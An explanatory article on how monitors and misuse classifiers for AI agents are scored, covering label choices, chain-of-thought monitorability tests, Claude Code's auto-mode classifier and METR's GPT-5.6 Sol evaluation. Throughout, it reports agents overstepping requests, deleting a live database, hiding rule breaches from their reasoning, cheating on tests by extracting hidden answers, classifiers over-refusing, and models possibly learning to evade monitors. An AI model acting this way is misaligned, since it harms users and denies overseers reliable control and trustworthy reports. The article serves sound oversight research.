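A monitor of an AI agent can read the agent's actions (such as the commands it runs), its outputs (the replies it gives people), its activations, or its written reasoning (the text it produces while working out what to do, also called the chain of thought). A misuse classifier reads users' requests, the model's replies, or both, and looks for people seeking help with something dangerous, such as making a weapon.

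A monitor's errors depend partly on what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the company's coding agent may act without asking the user. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could sway it. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on real examples of the agent overreaching. When the classifier read only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore scores monitors separately on reasoning alone, actions alone and all messages.

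### Four labels for agent monitors

Suppose a company wants to catch actions by its coding agent that the user would not have approved. It can score a monitor of the agent by four common labels, each with its own likely gap from that target:

| Label | How a case becomes positive | Likeliest gap from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A tester inserts a dangerous command or tells the agent to misbehave | Planted cases differ from what the agent does unprompted |
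| Exploited test | The agent passes a test by a forbidden shortcut | Exploits that nobody notices count as honest successes |
| Breach of written policy | The action matches a rule | The rules cover some approved actions and omit some harmful ones |
| Severity grade | A reviewer rates the harm above a set level | The grade depends on what the reviewer can see and on luck |

Planted behaviour gives the most certain labels, because the researchers know what they planted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

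These results don't show how the classifier handles harder cases. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A dangerous command that nobody requested hardly tests that judgement. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

In another test, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

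### Ruling on four hard cases

The labels disagree most when an agent's reasoning, its action and the user's wishes point in different directions:

| Case | Planted behaviour | Exploited test | Written policy | Severity grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans to delete failing tests, then fixes the bug properly | Positive if a tester asked for the plan | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| It deletes a live database that it took for a test copy | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |
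| It rewrites a test's expected results because the user asked it to | Negative | Positive if the label records any change to a test | Positive unless the policy allows for consent | Negative |
| It copies answers from a forbidden file, but its reasoning describes ordinary work | Positive if a tester asked for the copying | Positive | Positive | Positive if the reviewer sees the action and rates it as serious |

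An alert on the first case is a false positive for the company, because there was no action to block. For a researcher looking for agents that intend to work against their users, the same alert is a true positive, provided the plan was the agent's own.

The deleted database is a true positive for the company and a false positive for the researcher. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted instructions in material it reads, or it has a goal of its own. Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases, so a monitor used for blocking doesn't need to establish intent.

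An alert on the authorised change is an error for both, but a reviewer needs the user's messages to see this. An alert would be correct if the agent went beyond what the user asked for. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tries to overwrite the code's shared history, which the request did not cover.

An alert on the copied answers is a true positive for the company, and also for the researcher if the agent knew the file was off limits. Reviewers who labeled cases from the written reasoning would mark the alert as false, and would never discover the breach if the monitor raised no alert. The labels for such cases therefore have to come from the record of actions.

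### How a change of rule can reverse a ranking

Suppose a company tests two monitors on 100 difficult sessions. One reads only the agent's reasoning and the other reads only its actions:

| What happened | Sessions | Flagged by reasoning monitor | Flagged by action monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan, harmless action | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Harmful accident | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Authorised action that breaks a written rule | 20 | 2 | 10 |
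| Deliberate breach, absent from the reasoning | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Deliberate breach, openly planned | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 60 |

The better monitor depends on which sessions count as positive:

| What counts as positive | Recall, reasoning monitor | Precision, reasoning monitor | Recall, action monitor | Precision, action monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent intended to do wrong | 46/60 = 77% | 46/50 = 92% | 34/60 = 57% | 34/60 = 57% |
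| The agent did something the user would not have approved | 30/60 = 50% | 30/50 = 60% | 48/60 = 80% | 48/60 = 80% |
| The action broke a written rule | 32/80 = 40% | 32/50 = 64% | 58/80 = 72.5% | 58/60 = 97% |

The reasoning monitor is better at finding bad intent, and the action monitor is better at finding unapproved actions. Scoring by the written rules raises the action monitor's precision from 80% to 97%, but only because its 10 alerts on authorised actions then count as correct. If the company reported only the 97% figure, users would be surprised by how often the monitor interrupted work they had asked for.

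### Monitoring written reasoning

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed a set of tests, which several other groups have adopted, for how much a monitor can learn from written reasoning. As *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes them, the monitor sees the reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer. There are three types:

| Test | What the monitor looks for | Score |
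|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something the researchers added to the prompt influenced the answer | Combines sensitivity and specificity |
| Process | The steps needed to solve the task | Sensitivity only |
| Outcome property | A property of the final response, such as whether it is harmful | Geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity |

In an intervention test, researchers might add a hint that the answer is B. A run is positive if the prompt contains the hint and the model answers B, and sensitivity is the share of positive runs that the monitor flags. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes two specificities, one for runs with the hint in which the model gave another answer, and one for runs without a hint. The original score combines sensitivity with the geometric mean of the two specificities. *Learning to Be Monitored* leaves the second specificity out of its own score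 because it hardly varied between versions of the model. This is reasonable for comparing those versions, but a monitor could report hints that were not in the prompt without getting a lower score.

The label doesn't show that the hint caused the answer, because the model might have answered B anyway. Suppose it answers B in 40 of 100 runs with the hint and in 10 of 100 runs without it. The hint then caused about 30 of the 40 answers. If the monitor flags 24 of the 40, its sensitivity by the label is 60%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* divides this by the share of successes that the intervention must have caused, here 75%, which gives 80%. This can overstate the monitor's sensitivity, because it assumes that all 24 flags fell on answers the hint caused. If 10 of them fell on answers the model would have given anyway, the monitor found only 14 of the 30,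 or 47%.

These tests also have a different target from a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, so a monitor that finds hints reliably might still miss sabotage. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines the target as whether the added factor was among the key influences on the answer, since written reasoning can't record every detail of a computation.

Like balanced accuracy, the combined scores don't show which kind of error a monitor makes. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity has the same geometric mean, 0.6, as one with 60% of each, but the first flags 60% of harmless runs and the second flags 40%. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports the product of the two rates without taking the square root, so both monitors would score 0.36. The process tests measure only sensitivity, so they don't count false positives.

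Sometimes a test has no positives to score. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) ran the one publicly available outcome-property test on the language model DiffusionGemma, and the model never misbehaved. This is a good result for the model on that test, but it leaves the monitor's recall unknown.

Training can also change how much a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded several models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

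### How developers score monitors of their own agents

Anthropic measured its Claude Code classifier on two sets of real actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, which Anthropic reports as the false positive rate. It let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions. The classifier has two stages, and the second re-examines whatever the first flags. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones, so the second stage removed most of the false positives but also increased the misses.

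With only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise.

A test on vaguer requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job, produced much worse results, according to a second-hand account in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* A Claude model labeled the resulting 253 actions, with some human checking. The system let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%).

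Claude Code allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as edits to files inside the project. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of the dangerous ones among them. We calculate from these figures that it missed 64 of the 91 dangerous actions that reached it, and that another 51 never did. A better classifier could have caught the 64 but not the 51, so developers should report misses for the whole system as well as for the classifier.

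Anthropic also used severity grades to compare the classifier with manual approval. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, with one grade for how much harm the agent did and another for how explicitly the user had asked for it. The two grades together distinguish the deleted database from the authorised change. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

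These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily when the classifier was in use, because that would lower the 2.4% without reducing harm.

OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents with another language model. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of records in five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, and about 1,000 were rated moderate. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system. Those alerts are correct if the label is planted behaviour, but they are not evidence that agents misbehave on their own.

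OpenAI's monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. Its recall was therefore 100% on the misbehaviour that people noticed, but this is little evidence of its recall on subtler misbehaviour. As with the 10,000 transcripts, estimating how many cases it missed would require reviewing unflagged records.

### Flags on ordinary traffic

Developers of misuse classifiers usually have no labels showing which real requests are harmful, so they report the share of ordinary traffic the classifier flags and treat it as the false positive rate. This assumes that nearly all users are harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe an early Anthropic system that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and call this a substantial false positive rate.

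The flag rate is a weighted average of recall and the false positive rate. If *b* is the base rate of harmful requests, then

flag rate − false positive rate = *b* × (recall − false positive rate)

The flag rate is therefore higher than the false positive rate whenever some requests are harmful and the classifier flags a larger share of them than of harmless requests. The difference hardly matters for the early system, because its false positive rate would still be 43.4% even if 1% of requests were harmful and it refused them all.

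The approximation gets worse as classifiers improve. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a newer Anthropic system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. They don't report checking whether those flags were correct. Several different situations could produce the same figure:

| Harmful requests per million | Caught | False flags | Recall | False positive rate |
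|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | Undefined | 0.050% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 90% | 0.041% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.005% |
| 500 | 50 | 450 | 10% | 0.045% |

In the third row, the flag rate is ten times the false positive rate. The last two rows have the same flag rate and the same number of harmful requests, but one classifier catches nine times as many of them as the other. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about misses from a flag rate, and a fall in it could mean fewer false alerts or fewer harmful requests caught. The Anthropic researchers measured detection with separate tests in which people tried to get past the classifiers.

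Other developers may read flags in the opposite way. In its August 2026 post, Anthropic mentions a company where about 10% of coding sessions include a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the Claude Code classifier is "doing real work". Neither reading is justified without a review of the blocked actions.

Flag rates are also hard to compare between publications. Sharma and colleagues tested an improved system on 5,000 conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, over a model without classifiers. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. Its announcement of the newer system said the rise affected "harmless queries", although the sample was ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues quote 0.38% as the older system's refusal rate and compare it with 0.05% for their newer system.

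That comparison suggests a fall of almost 90%. But Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.073% for their version of the older design, so the like-for-like fall is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The researchers preferred the final system because it used less compute and resisted attacks better.

The flag rate can also be low across all traffic but high for some users. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved system raised false positives only slightly on production traffic, but more noticeably on chemistry-related queries. Chemists are a small share of users, so even if the system often refused them, the overall rate would barely change.

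Detectors can rank differently on ordinary traffic than on look-alike negatives. Kramár and colleagues compared one of their cyberattack probes, trained partly on long inputs, with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The language model had the lower false positive rate on ordinary prompts (0.3% against 0.6%), but the probe had the lower rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks (7.0% against 14.1%). The language model had the better overall score, 2.04% against 2.38%, but that score weighted false alerts on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on security questions. A company whose customers are mostly security engineers might reasonably choose the probe.

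Clio, a tool Anthropic described in *Clio* (2024), can help staff look for misses in ordinary traffic. It groups conversations by topic, so staff can look for topics that seem concerning but that the safety classifiers rarely flag. *Clio* reports that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extremely sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a group about role-play on sensitive themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been within the rules, but they are a good place for reviewers to look for misses.

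Error rates also depend on how a classifier's refusals are counted. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models could screen biological sequences for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless sequences. Measured recall was about ten times higher when refusals were counted as alerts than when they were left out. For example, if a model refuses 76 of 100 toxins and flags 2 of the other 24, its recall is 78% with refusals counted as alerts and 8% with them left out. Counting refusals as alerts is fairer if a refusal stops an order for the sequence, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the toxin.

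### How METR's treatment of cheating changed a headline result

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced a similar choice when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

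METR gave the model a set of software tasks and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such runs:

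| Cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose a model attempts a long task 20 times, solving it honestly in 6 runs, failing honestly in 6 and cheating in 8. Its success rate is 30% (6/20) if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% (6/12) if METR discards those runs, and 70% (14/20) if METR counts them as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so this task would be longer than the model's time horizon under the first rule and well within it under the third.

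The estimate also depends on how well reviewers detect cheating. If they missed 4 of the 8 cheating runs in the example, these false negatives would count as successes, and METR's usual rule would give 10/20, or 50%, instead of 30%. False positives would make the model look less capable than it is.

Each rule suits a different measurement. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but may understate what it could do if it followed the rules. Counting it as success measures how often the model's work is scored as a pass, whether or not it cheated. Discarding the runs with cheating estimates honest ability only if the model would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is doubtful if it cheats most when it is stuck. In METR's data, discarding them also left no results for several of the long tasks that are most informative.

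METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so 270 hours is far outside their range. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

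METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was obvious enough for OpenAI to detect and report. If later models showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to evade detection. A developer whose monitor raises fewer alerts on a new model therefore has to find out whether the model behaves better or the monitor misses more misbehaviour.
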